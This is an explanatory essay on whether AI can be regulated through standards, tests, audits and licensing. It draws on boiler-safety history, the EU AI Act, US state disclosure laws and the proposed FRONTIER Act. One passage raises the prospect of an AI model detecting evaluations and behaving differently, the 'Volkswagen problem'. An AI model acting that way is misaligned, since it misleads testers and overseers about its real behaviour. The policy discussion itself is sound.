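# Whether and how AI can be regulated through technical standards, tests and audits

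## What regulating AI by standards, tests and audits means

Governments oversee aircraft, medicines and company accounts in roughly the same way. Someone writes down what the product or company must do, someone checks whether it does, and a public authority steps in when the check fails. Proposals to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by standards, tests and audits would apply this method to computer systems that learn from data. The method is harder to apply to these systems because engineers train a model instead of writing the rules by which the system reaches its answers. A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the outputs are right on example data, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers how it will behave on a new case. An AI inspector therefore learns much less from examining the model than an aircraft inspector learns from the drawings, and has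 to rely on tests and on reasons for trusting them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that this kind of oversight needs standards for what counts as safe enough, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. It adds that an auditor achieves little by confirming that a company kept its promises if those promises were trivial.

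### From a law to a decision

Several steps lie between a law and a decision about a product. The law states a goal, a standard turns the goal into something a person can check, a test produces a result, an audit establishes whether the result can be relied on, and a regulator acts on failures.

Suppose a country requires any AI model that sorts emergency patients by urgency to be "adequately accurate". That phrase is too vague to test, so a committee writes a standard under which the model may rank at most 2% of urgent patients as able to wait. A laboratory tests the model on the records of 1,000 urgent patients. The model ranks 14 of them, or 1.4%, as able to wait, and passes. An auditor then examines how the laboratory got this result and finds that the records came from the hospital that had supplied the training data. The model may have learned that hospital's forms, patients and abbreviations,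 so the 1.4% is weak evidence of how it would perform at any other hospital, and the regulator suspends sales.

Nobody in this story has shown that the model is dangerous. It might do just as well everywhere else. The auditor showed only that the evidence for the pass was bad, and the regulator's decision rests on a further rule about who carries the doubt, which here is the company. (How far 14 misses in 1,000 could vouch for the true rate, even with untainted records, is a separate, statistical matter.)

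A model that labels every patient urgent would pass the standard because it misses nobody, but it would cause long delays. A careful committee would also have capped false alarms. Choosing 2% rather than 1% or 5% is a judgement about how many missed heart attacks a country will accept in return for faster triage, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

The European Union's AI Act is a real example of a vague law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no number, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced as *Annex III* on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes emergency triage of patients. The accuracy requirement will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to the same website's *Article 15* page. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and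 Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the checks into two kinds. Some have a yes or no answer, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates. Others need judgement, such as whether the accuracy threshold suits the use. European standards bodies have the job of turning as many of the judgement checks as they can into yes-or-no checks.

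### Kinds of standard

A standard is a written specification of what a product or organisation must do, or of how to check it. Standards can be very detailed. The American federal standard for children's booster seats, which is legally binding, runs to more than 18,000 words, according to *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023). It specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). Many other standards begin as voluntary agreements within an industry. A government may later make them compulsory, or accept compliance with them as one way of obeying a law.

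A design standard prescribes the means. In the triage case, it might require the company to train its model on records from at least ten hospitals. A performance standard, such as the 2% limit, prescribes the result and lets the company choose the means. A management standard requires the company to run a process for finding and reducing risks, such as collecting reports of missed patients, investigating each one, and keeping the files for inspectors. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) ties these types to stages of a firm's work. Design rules, which it calls technology-based, apply to what the firm does, performance rules to the results, and management rules to how the firm plans.

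Some performance standards are much tighter than others. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) compares two possible rules about plants beside a railway. One forbids growth that becomes a "fire hazard", while the other requires plants to be kept at least three feet from the track. Requiring an AI system to be "adequately accurate" is like the first rule, and setting a 2% error limit is like the second. The tighter rule is easier to enforce but can fail to prevent fires, since dry brush four feet from the track can still burn.

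Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues reported said that performance rules cause the least trouble where someone can measure performance directly, as with a monitor in a smokestack. Nobody can measure the rate of nuclear meltdowns that way, so regulators have to predict it. AI poses both sorts of problem, because missed triage cases are common enough to count but catastrophes are not. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) emphasize a different contrast, between narrow tools and general ones. They argue that an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, but that a uniform test fits badly on a model that people use for research, coding and drafting. They therefore want regulators to rely mainly on management rules, with tighter rules for a few well-understood dangers.

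Food safety regulation changed in a similar way in the 1990s. American meat inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry firms to identify the points in production where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it, and record what they did when a reading exceeded the limit. The analogy is fair, because a quick look at an AI product can also miss its faults. But Coglianese and Lazer concede that people disagree about what good management is, and a firm can keep thorough records and still make a bad product.

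### Tests, audits and auditors

A test, which AI researchers usually call an evaluation, gives an AI system set tasks and scores its performance. An audit checks a company's claims, systems or conduct against stated criteria. An auditor may run tests, but may also read internal records, interview staff and ask, as in the triage case, where the test data came from.

The term "audit" has no settled meaning. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports that in International Organization for Standardization (ISO) terminology, auditors assess processes and evaluators assess products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" in nearly the opposite way, for checks on the technology, and uses "assurance" for checks on technology and process together.

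People also classify audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a contractual stake, such as a hospital inspecting a model it is buying. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent outsider. Consultants whom the developer hires and pays are harder to classify. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts them as second parties, including big accounting firms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls hired auditors "external" and reserves "third-party" for people the company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by contrast, treats work by journalists and academics as valuable oversight that falls outside the conventional meaning of an audit.

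A reader therefore learns rather little from an audit's label. It helps more to know who chose and paid the auditor, and how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade an audit by the auditor's access and by the audit's depth and method. The lowest level leaves the auditor relying on much of what the company says, while the highest would let the auditor rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

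### Certificates, licences and built-in controls

Certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements, according to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page. This assurance does not by itself carry a legal guarantee, according to the ISO vocabulary quoted on the *Attestation* page of Gaia-X, a European data-sharing project. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a certification scheme for AI drawn up by Malta's technology regulator. Auditors approved by the regulator first check that a system works correctly and that its code matches what the maker has disclosed. A later audit uses live data to check whether those assurances still hold.

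A licence is the state's permission to do something that is illegal without it. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until an agency has approved it. Licensing and certification can overlap, since a law may make permission depend on a certificate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification schemes for self-driving vehicles and their operators, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of the Act as in effect a driving test for the vehicle. The fictional triage company needed no licence, so the regulator acted only after the model was on sale. Under licensing, the auditor's finding would have kept the model from entering hospitals, rather than leading to its withdrawal after they had started using it.

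The European Act also puts a check before the sale. Providers of high-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. In certain cases an outside organisation that a member state has designated, a "notified body", carries it out, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?*

Some controls can be built into the technology itself as technical mechanisms, which are features of chips, software or outputs that enforce a rule or leave evidence of whether someone has followed it. Brundage and colleagues describe chip designs that could confirm that a company's training run stayed under a computing limit without revealing the company's secrets. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a rule might require chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with the details of a crisis line. Verma and colleagues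 report that Chinese rules require providers to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Such mechanisms can reduce inspectors' work, but someone still has to check the mechanisms themselves.

### Models, companies and uses

In the triage story, the model and the product were one thing, made by one firm. More often, a large developer trains a general-purpose model, a smaller firm adapts it for triage, and a hospital uses it. A rule can apply at any of these stages, and the choice of stage matters a good deal.

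Rules about uses apply to anyone who uses AI for a sensitive task, however simple the model. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is an example. Rules about models apply to a system because of what it can do, regardless of how it is used. They usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws tend to identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Rules about companies govern conduct, such as how a developer protects its models from theft, who in the firm can stop a release, and what the firm does with models it never sells. The EU AI Act covers both risky uses and capable general-purpose models, as AGORA's *EU AI Act* summary notes.

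Suspending the triage product leaves the general model underneath it on sale, and a dozen other medical products may have the same flaw. Restricting the general model would affect all of those, but also harmless products. Brundage and colleagues favour examining the whole company, because a model can do harm while the developer is using it internally, before any customer sees it. They add that an audit of a firm that builds on another company's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

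Reed and colleagues explain why a law should not place every duty on one party, which would then have to answer for things it can neither see nor control. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while hospitals or banks know the use but may never hear about the weaknesses. The firms in between adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less skilled than the developer.

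### Four questions that run together

Much of the argument over regulating AI mixes up four questions. One is whether regulation is possible, which depends on whether any test can tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one and whether a regulator can reach people who would rather avoid regulation.

Audits that give more assurance cost more, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and automation will not remove all of that cost. Even flexible rules can hurt small firms. Coglianese and colleagues reported that some would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work out how to meet a performance target.

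A rule can also achieve its goal at a price firms can afford and still be a bad idea. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish whether a regulation achieves its goal from whether its benefits exceed its costs. For AI, the second question depends heavily on what the system is compared with. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to compare a system's mistakes with those of the people who do the job now. If nurses in the fictional country miss 4% of urgent cases, suspending a model that misses 1.4% could lead to more deaths, assuming the 1.4% rate holds elsewhere.

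Setting standards for AI also raises the question of legitimacy, or who has the right to decide what the standards require. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that industry-led standards bodies have the standing to define "fair" or "representative", although they set good standards for physical products such as booster seats. Legitimacy matters even more for chatbots, because their outputs are words, and a government that sets standards for them may be deciding what people can read.

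Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person can believe that AI tests are cheap and accurate and still think the state should not require them. Another may strongly favor strict rules but doubt that any existing test could support them.

Four views dominate the debate. Supporters hold that standards, tests and audits can govern AI much as they govern aircraft and medicines, and that work and money can supply what is missing. Others accept these instruments but disagree about who should hold them: the companies, private verifiers licensed by a government, or the state itself. Those who favour the state tend to find the alternatives too weak. Sceptics argue that regulating AI is impossible or too hard because the technology changes too fast, spreads too easily and is difficult to measure. Some critics raise an objection that better testing would not answer. They argue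 that rules about what an AI system may output are rules about speech, and that a safety standard can give the state control over what machines, and the people who use them, may say.

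## The case that AI can be regulated this way

People who think that standards, tests and audits can govern AI argue that regulators can manage without fully understanding it, and few of them claim that anyone understands it well. In their view, societies have made other dangerous technologies safer before fully understanding them, and the gravest risks from AI come from identifiable products made by a few large developers. A law can set the goal and leave the changing technical detail to standards. Outsiders with access to a company can verify what the public cannot see. Credible checks also help the company by making its products easier to sell, insure and trust.

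The argument depends heavily on its historical claim, since much of the rest describes arrangements that someone would still have to build for AI. Steam boilers are a good test of that claim because they killed thousands of people before engineers eventually brought them under control.

### A few large developers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, treated the most capable models as a matter of public safety. Contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from universities and policy institutes, so the idea had some support inside the companies that such rules would bind. Starting with these models is practical because training one takes so much computing power that few firms can afford it, and an inspector can find those firms easily.

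This argument does not extend to the rest of AI. Coglianese and Crum describe an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. It had learned from the records of mostly male applicants, and a firm of any size could build a tool with the same fault. The argument would also weaken if small groups came to match the large developers, or if dangerous models spread as files that anyone could download.

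### What happened with steam boilers

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The blast brought down part of the building, fire destroyed the rest, and 58 people died. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in The Locomotive, the magazine of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, records that the company's own inspector had examined the boiler on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it safe. The factory did not light it again until 19 March, the day before the explosion.

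Rivets joined the overlapping plates of the boiler's shell in what is known as a lap seam. Cracks in a lap seam start on the surfaces where the plates touch. Nobody can see them from inside or outside the boiler, and they can run a long way before they break through and leak. The insurer had an obvious interest in calling the crack undetectable, but five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test could find such cracks. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-seam boiler.

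Massachusetts law already required boilers to have a fusible plug, which melts and lets steam escape if the water falls too low. The plug at Brockton was intact, because low water was not the problem.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after another explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn in December 1906. The first rules were short. A board of five people drafted them, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The rules limited steam pressure (to 25 pounds per square inch in cast-iron boilers) and covered the performance of plugs and rivets.

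Ohio's law is a better example of acting before understanding. In May 1910 three boilers, installed the previous autumn, blew up at a tin-plate mill in Canton and killed at least fifteen people. Experts disagreed about the cause, according to the magazine Farm Collector. One blamed the hurried reconnection of a boiler after repairs and ruled out low water, while another blamed low water followed by a rush of cold water. Two inspection bills had failed in the previous legislative session. In 1911, without waiting for the experts to agree, legislators passed a law that required yearly inspections and created a board to write the detailed rules.

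Nobody solved the inspection problem that Brockton had exposed, so regulators restricted the boilers themselves. Ohio banned the building of lap-seam boilers from July 1912 and required a joint in which the plates meet edge to edge under a riveted cover. Owners could keep many of the old boilers but had to run them at lower pressure. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of California's boiler rules by Cook, an engineer in the state's pressure vessel unit, lists the factors of safety that states required in 1921. The factor of safety is the pressure at which a boiler should burst divided by the highest pressure at which it may run. California required a factor of 4.5 for a lap-seam boiler up to ten years old and 5.5 for one over twenty. A boiler that should burst at 450 pounds per square inch could therefore run at 100 for its first ten years but only at about 82 after twenty. Massachusetts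 required a factor of 8 for second-hand lap-seam boilers, which would have limited the same boiler to about 56.

Manufacturers found it expensive to satisfy rules that differed from state to state. Farm Collector also repeats a claim that boilers banned elsewhere were dumped in Ohio before it had its own law, freshly painted and tarred to look sound. ASME's Boiler Code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, offered states a common set of rules in 114 small pages. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of backing propaganda for state control of boiler design.

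The states adopted the ASME code anyway. Cook's list for 1921 shows seven of them, including New York, Pennsylvania and California, applying it to new boilers. Inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919, aiming for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1925 California required its inspectors to score 75% on the board's examination. Today 49 of the 50 states have written parts of the code into law, according to ASME.

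### How much the boiler rules achieved

Counts of boiler explosions before the code are patchy. For 1880, ASME gives 159 in the United States, while Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, which drew on the Hartford company's records, gives 170, with 259 people killed. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. About 100,000 were in service by the end of the decade, so roughly one in 500 exploded in a typical year, and a somewhat higher share in the early years, when there were fewer boilers. By Cook's figures, 300 to 400 violent explosions killed 400 to 500 people a year in the early 1900s.

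The figures for 2000 look very different. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports 2,686 accidents that year, but in a much wider class of equipment that includes water heaters and unfired tanks. It attributes seven deaths to burner failure and one to faulty design or fabrication, with six more unexplained.

Deaths fell enormously, but a comparison across most of a century cannot show how much of the fall came from the code, because much else changed too. Insurers had been inspecting American boilers since 1866, long before the states did. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper Fitch wrote for actuaries in about 1916, points to new laws that made employers compensate injured workers. It also reports that factories were replacing two or three small boilers with a single large one, which left fewer to explode. Electric power later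 took over much of the work, though it had not yet made a serious difference when Fitch wrote. Rising steam pressure would have tended to increase deaths, since a typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and at 80 in 1890.

Locomotives offer somewhat clearer evidence. Railway companies mostly left their boilers uninsured, so insurers' inspections can explain little of what happened to them. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, began requiring its approval for the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions in the latest year or two of figures. That is a short period, and explosions vary from year to year, but the drop does suggest that the rules helped reduce explosions. It is hard to say how much of the longer decline they explain.

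### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers in 1905 knew why boilers burst. They could not see a particular crack, but they could calculate the pressure that sound plates would bear and divide it by five to set a safe limit. Nobody can do the same for an AI model, because nobody has a measure of how much strain its good behaviour will bear. Aircraft software has no breaking strength either, and aviation regulators had to find another method. Ohio could also prohibit the lap seam because it was known to be a bad joint. Nobody knows which features of an AI model's design, if any, are comparable flaws, so a regulator would have to identify one before prohibiting it.

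A boiler also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. An AI model may detect when it is being tested and act differently, so a good result can mislead even an honest tester. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode on AI law, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss deception in safety evaluations as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed diesel cars to run clean during emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that program, but a model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

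The boiler rules also came out of a long run of disasters. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, looked for the same pattern in other technologies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes asking several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny various technologies had received over time. In their scores, scrutiny tended either to jump after an accident that killed many people or to rise slowly over decades. Brundage warns against taking the details too seriously, but Brockton and Canton fit the pattern. This makes boilers an awkward model for AI regulation. Learning from explosions was tolerable because each one, however terrible, was local. If the worst AI accidents would be much larger, regulators need rules that work before the first one happens.

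In other ways AI ought to be easier to regulate than boilers were. Boiler inspectors had to visit factories and sawmills all over the country, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Testers can also run a model through a million cases without hurting anybody. The boiler history supports the fairly modest claim that people can reduce a danger they cannot detect in the individual case, provided they know roughly what causes it and can leave a wide safety margin, though meeting those conditions is the hard part for AI.

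### Goals in law, details in standards

California's boiler rules show how a legislature can regulate a technology that keeps changing. The statute left the content of the rules to a commission, which had the power "to fix standards". Legislators could have put every detail into the statute, as Cook notes, but that would have been inflexible. The commission set up committees in San Francisco and Los Angeles, whose unpaid members came from boiler makers, an oil company that used boilers, insurers, city governments and unions. The committees met in 1915 and 1916, the commission held public hearings, and the orders took effect in January 1917.

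The first orders reprinted the whole ASME code. By 1925 the commission had revised the orders, and it declared the code part of them and told people where to buy a copy. The revision also added definitions of welding methods. ASME's code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition, and over 800 volunteers work on it at any one time, which is more upkeep than any legislature could have managed.

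Supporters want something similar for AI, with a short law that names the harm to avoid and technical bodies that revise the tests as models change. The arrangement clearly can work, but it was slow. Nearly twelve years passed between the Brockton explosion and California's orders, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The arrangement also depends on the law stating a goal that engineers can translate into a number, which is much easier for "do not burst" than for "do not discriminate".

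### Outsiders with access

Brundage argues that companies should not assess their own safety and security, whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. Electricity and the internet were normal technologies, and whole industries developed to make appliances safe and protect people's card details online, without their founders having to believe that the technology would be catastrophic.

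A member of the public can try out a chatbot but cannot see how the company trained it, which internal tests it failed or who decided to release it. An auditor with access to non-public information could examine all of that. Developers might also take more care if audits assured them that their rivals were following the same standards and not skipping steps to get ahead.

The practical details are less settled. AVERI staff helped to write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". A better one would specify when a company must let auditors see information about training, and whether they should work on the company's premises or on its laptops to protect its secrets. Some tools may reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. BenchRisk, by Brundage's colleague Sean McGregor, grades the quality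 of AI benchmarks. Auditors could use it to grade a company's internal tests and vouch for them publicly without revealing the test data.

Boiler inspection supports this part of the argument. According to the table Fitch reproduces, Hartford's inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Owners who fixed some of those probably avoided explosions. But the inspectors could climb inside the boiler and knew what corrosion looked like. At Brockton, an outsider with full access examined the fatal seam and passed it. Access does not help an auditor who cannot recognise the fault, and the most thorough audits of AI are not yet feasible.

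### Why companies might want to be checked

Boiler insurers made money by preventing explosions. They spent about half of their premium income on inspections, by Fitch's account, and cutting that spending risked a large rise in losses. Factory owners gained too, since preventing an explosion was worth more to them than being reimbursed for one. California accepted insurers' inspections in place of its own, which spared the state much of the work.

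Standards may also have helped sales. Western boiler makers had worried that a national code would let eastern firms dominate the market. But Cook reports that California's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after the code's adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. The code evidently did not ruin the firm's business, but one firm's success is weak evidence that standards helped sales, and a war in those years increased demand for machinery of all kinds.

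Brundage hopes for similar pressure on AI developers. Insurers could charge less for audited systems, large customers could insist on audits before buying, and investors could ask about safety before putting in money. Many business customers already worry that an AI system will delete their files or invent legal cases, so they have a reason to pay for assurance.

These customers will pay mainly for protection against their own losses. A hospital or law firm gains little by paying extra to reduce the chance that the same model helps a stranger build a weapon. Compensation laws partly solved the equivalent problem for boilers by making employers pay for injuries to other people, and AI might need comparable liability rules. Even then, rare disasters would be hard to insure. Fitch compared predicting boiler catastrophes to predicting earthquakes, and concluded that the wisest course was to provide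 the best possible inspection. Boiler insurers had fifty years of loss records by then, which insurers of frontier AI do not have.

### When products differ too much for one rule

The boiler code could prescribe joints and rivets because boilers resemble one another, but Coglianese and Crum point out that AI systems differ in purpose, internal design, training method and data, and that they keep changing after release. A regulator who tried to write one design rule for all of them would need to know more than the firms do, and might make things worse. A ban on racial data in AI models, for example, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postal code, and could prevent developers from checking whether it does.

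Coglianese and Crum propose the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer described, in which each firm plans for its own risks. An AI developer would have to write down what its system is for, how it could fail and whom it could harm, then adopt procedures to reduce those risks, test whether they work, and revise the plan when they do not. Firms might also have to attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and open their records to regulators or outside auditors. Coglianese and Crum compare such rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but, unlike a fixed guardrail, works only while someone holds the other end.

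Coglianese and Crum apply this to a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car struck a woman who was crossing a road at night. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine what she was or whether their paths would cross, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan would perhaps have asked for more testing at night. This is a guess, but it illustrates an advantage they see in the method. The reviewer only has to spot a gap in one company's plan, while the author of a fixed rule would have had to foresee the problem for every company.

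Regulation need not be equally strict for every AI system. A regulator could start by asking whether a person doing the same job would face safety rules, and how much harm the system could do at worst. A streaming service that recommends a bad film may lose a customer, while a robot that delivers pizza by car could kill someone. If a system has a poor record, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the plan for managing its risks. Parts of the EU AI Act already work this way. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk in a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life.

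There is some evidence that management rules reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Bennear, which linked state laws requiring pollution-prevention plans to lower toxic emissions, and a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, which linked hazard planning to fewer foodborne illnesses. However, regulators can tell whether such plans are working by counting emissions and illnesses, which they could not do for AI catastrophes that have yet to happen.

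Critics object that under this system firms write their own rules. Each company decides which risks go into its plan, how much risk is acceptable and what counts as a sufficient test. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warns that AI risk management is on course to produce practices that suit large technology companies and their mostly technical experts but do not reduce harm enough. Coglianese and Crum partly agree, writing that without continuing oversight firms may "go through the motions" when they produce their plans.

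Coglianese and Crum reply that regulators or other third parties must audit the plans and how firms carry them out, and that firms must disclose enough to make the audit meaningful. This seems to work for a negligent firm, because an auditor can discover the neglect, but it works less well for a diligent firm that wants something the public does not. A social media company, for example, might have excellent procedures for maximising the time people spend watching. Coglianese and Crum do want regulators to ask what objective a company has given its system, but a regulator who rejects that objective has gone beyond checking management and started to set the goal. A regulator who rejects the level of risk a company accepts is also setting a goal. Without a limit set by someone outside the company, the maker of an emergency-triage model could plan, document and check its work conscientiously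 for years while the model missed one urgent patient in ten.

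## Whether companies, licensed verifiers or the state should do the checking

Someone outside the company could set that limit, but supporters of regulation disagree about who should set it, who should check that developers stay within it, and who should be able to stop a release. American lawmakers, officials and companies have tried or proposed many arrangements since 2025. Most concern frontier models and catastrophic harm, so they would not affect the triage company. They range from the mildest, which let a developer make all of these decisions as long as it is open about them, to the strictest, which leave them to the state.

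### Disclosure laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, one of the milder AI laws, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most capable models. A covered company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. All covered companies must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

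New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes all three as "closely related" frontier-safety statutes in a passage about transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

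Under the California and New York laws, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to release a model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making nerve gas. If its own tests find that a new model gives such help and the developer releases the model anyway, California can fine the developer for breaking the promise. If the developer had promised only to "consider" the test results, the same release would probably have been lawful.

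Disclosure is still useful because it lets customers and journalists compare what rival companies promise, and gives officials a record of accidents that they would otherwise hear about late or never. But a duty to report is weak unless it clearly defines what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

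### The White House accord

President Joe Biden addressed frontier safety before the states did, in an October 2023 executive order on governing the risks of AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration dropped that approach to focus on winning an AI race with China and removing regulation it considered burdensome, while states kept passing AI laws. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the White House's attitude changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, and officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks began to take them seriously.

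In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports these terms in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

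The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company writes the standards that its controls have to meet.

The accord goes further than California in one respect, since California does not require an outside auditor. Six rivals have also accepted the same dates, which may ease a careful company's fear of falling behind its competitors. That reassurance is limited because Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, and any of the six could quietly do less than the others.

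### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose creating an industry of private regulators. They worry that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to themselves lack the incentive. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private bodies that can achieve it. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these bodies, but could choose which.

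Suppose a country wants delivery robots to injure fewer than one pedestrian for every million kilometres they travel. One licensed regulator might rely on computer simulations, and another might require months of supervised driving. The government judges regulators by how many people their approved robots injure, whatever method they use, and revokes a regulator's licence if the number is too high. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to stay under the limit wins customers, so competition ought to produce better methods over time.

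The private body writes the detailed rules and checks that companies follow them, which goes beyond ordinary auditing. It is also more than self-regulation, because the public authority sets the goal and can shut out a private regulator that does the job badly. But this arrangement works only where the government can count the harm, so it suits robot injuries much better than AI catastrophes.

### The FRONTIER Act

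Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have taken a version of this idea furthest. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have created licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have licensed and overseen them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced it as a national, risk-based framework.

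The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer could not avoid these requirements by splitting the training into stages.

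A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would also have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over the previous 36 months, would have to retain an IVO as well. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

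A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest one, even if it was building something very powerful that it was not selling yet. The bill would let a Commerce official raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

The annual auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework, and everything else the company does about risk, is good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares the IVO's work to an independent crash test.

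The bill's pass mark is odd. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that "a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. Taken literally, the bill would let the model pass as long as the chance of that accident is below 5%. Many people would find a 5% chance outrageous, and another IVO could reach a different answer by assuming larger benefits or a smaller accident. Because the IVO would choose the numbers that go into Congress's formula, it would in practice set much of the limit.

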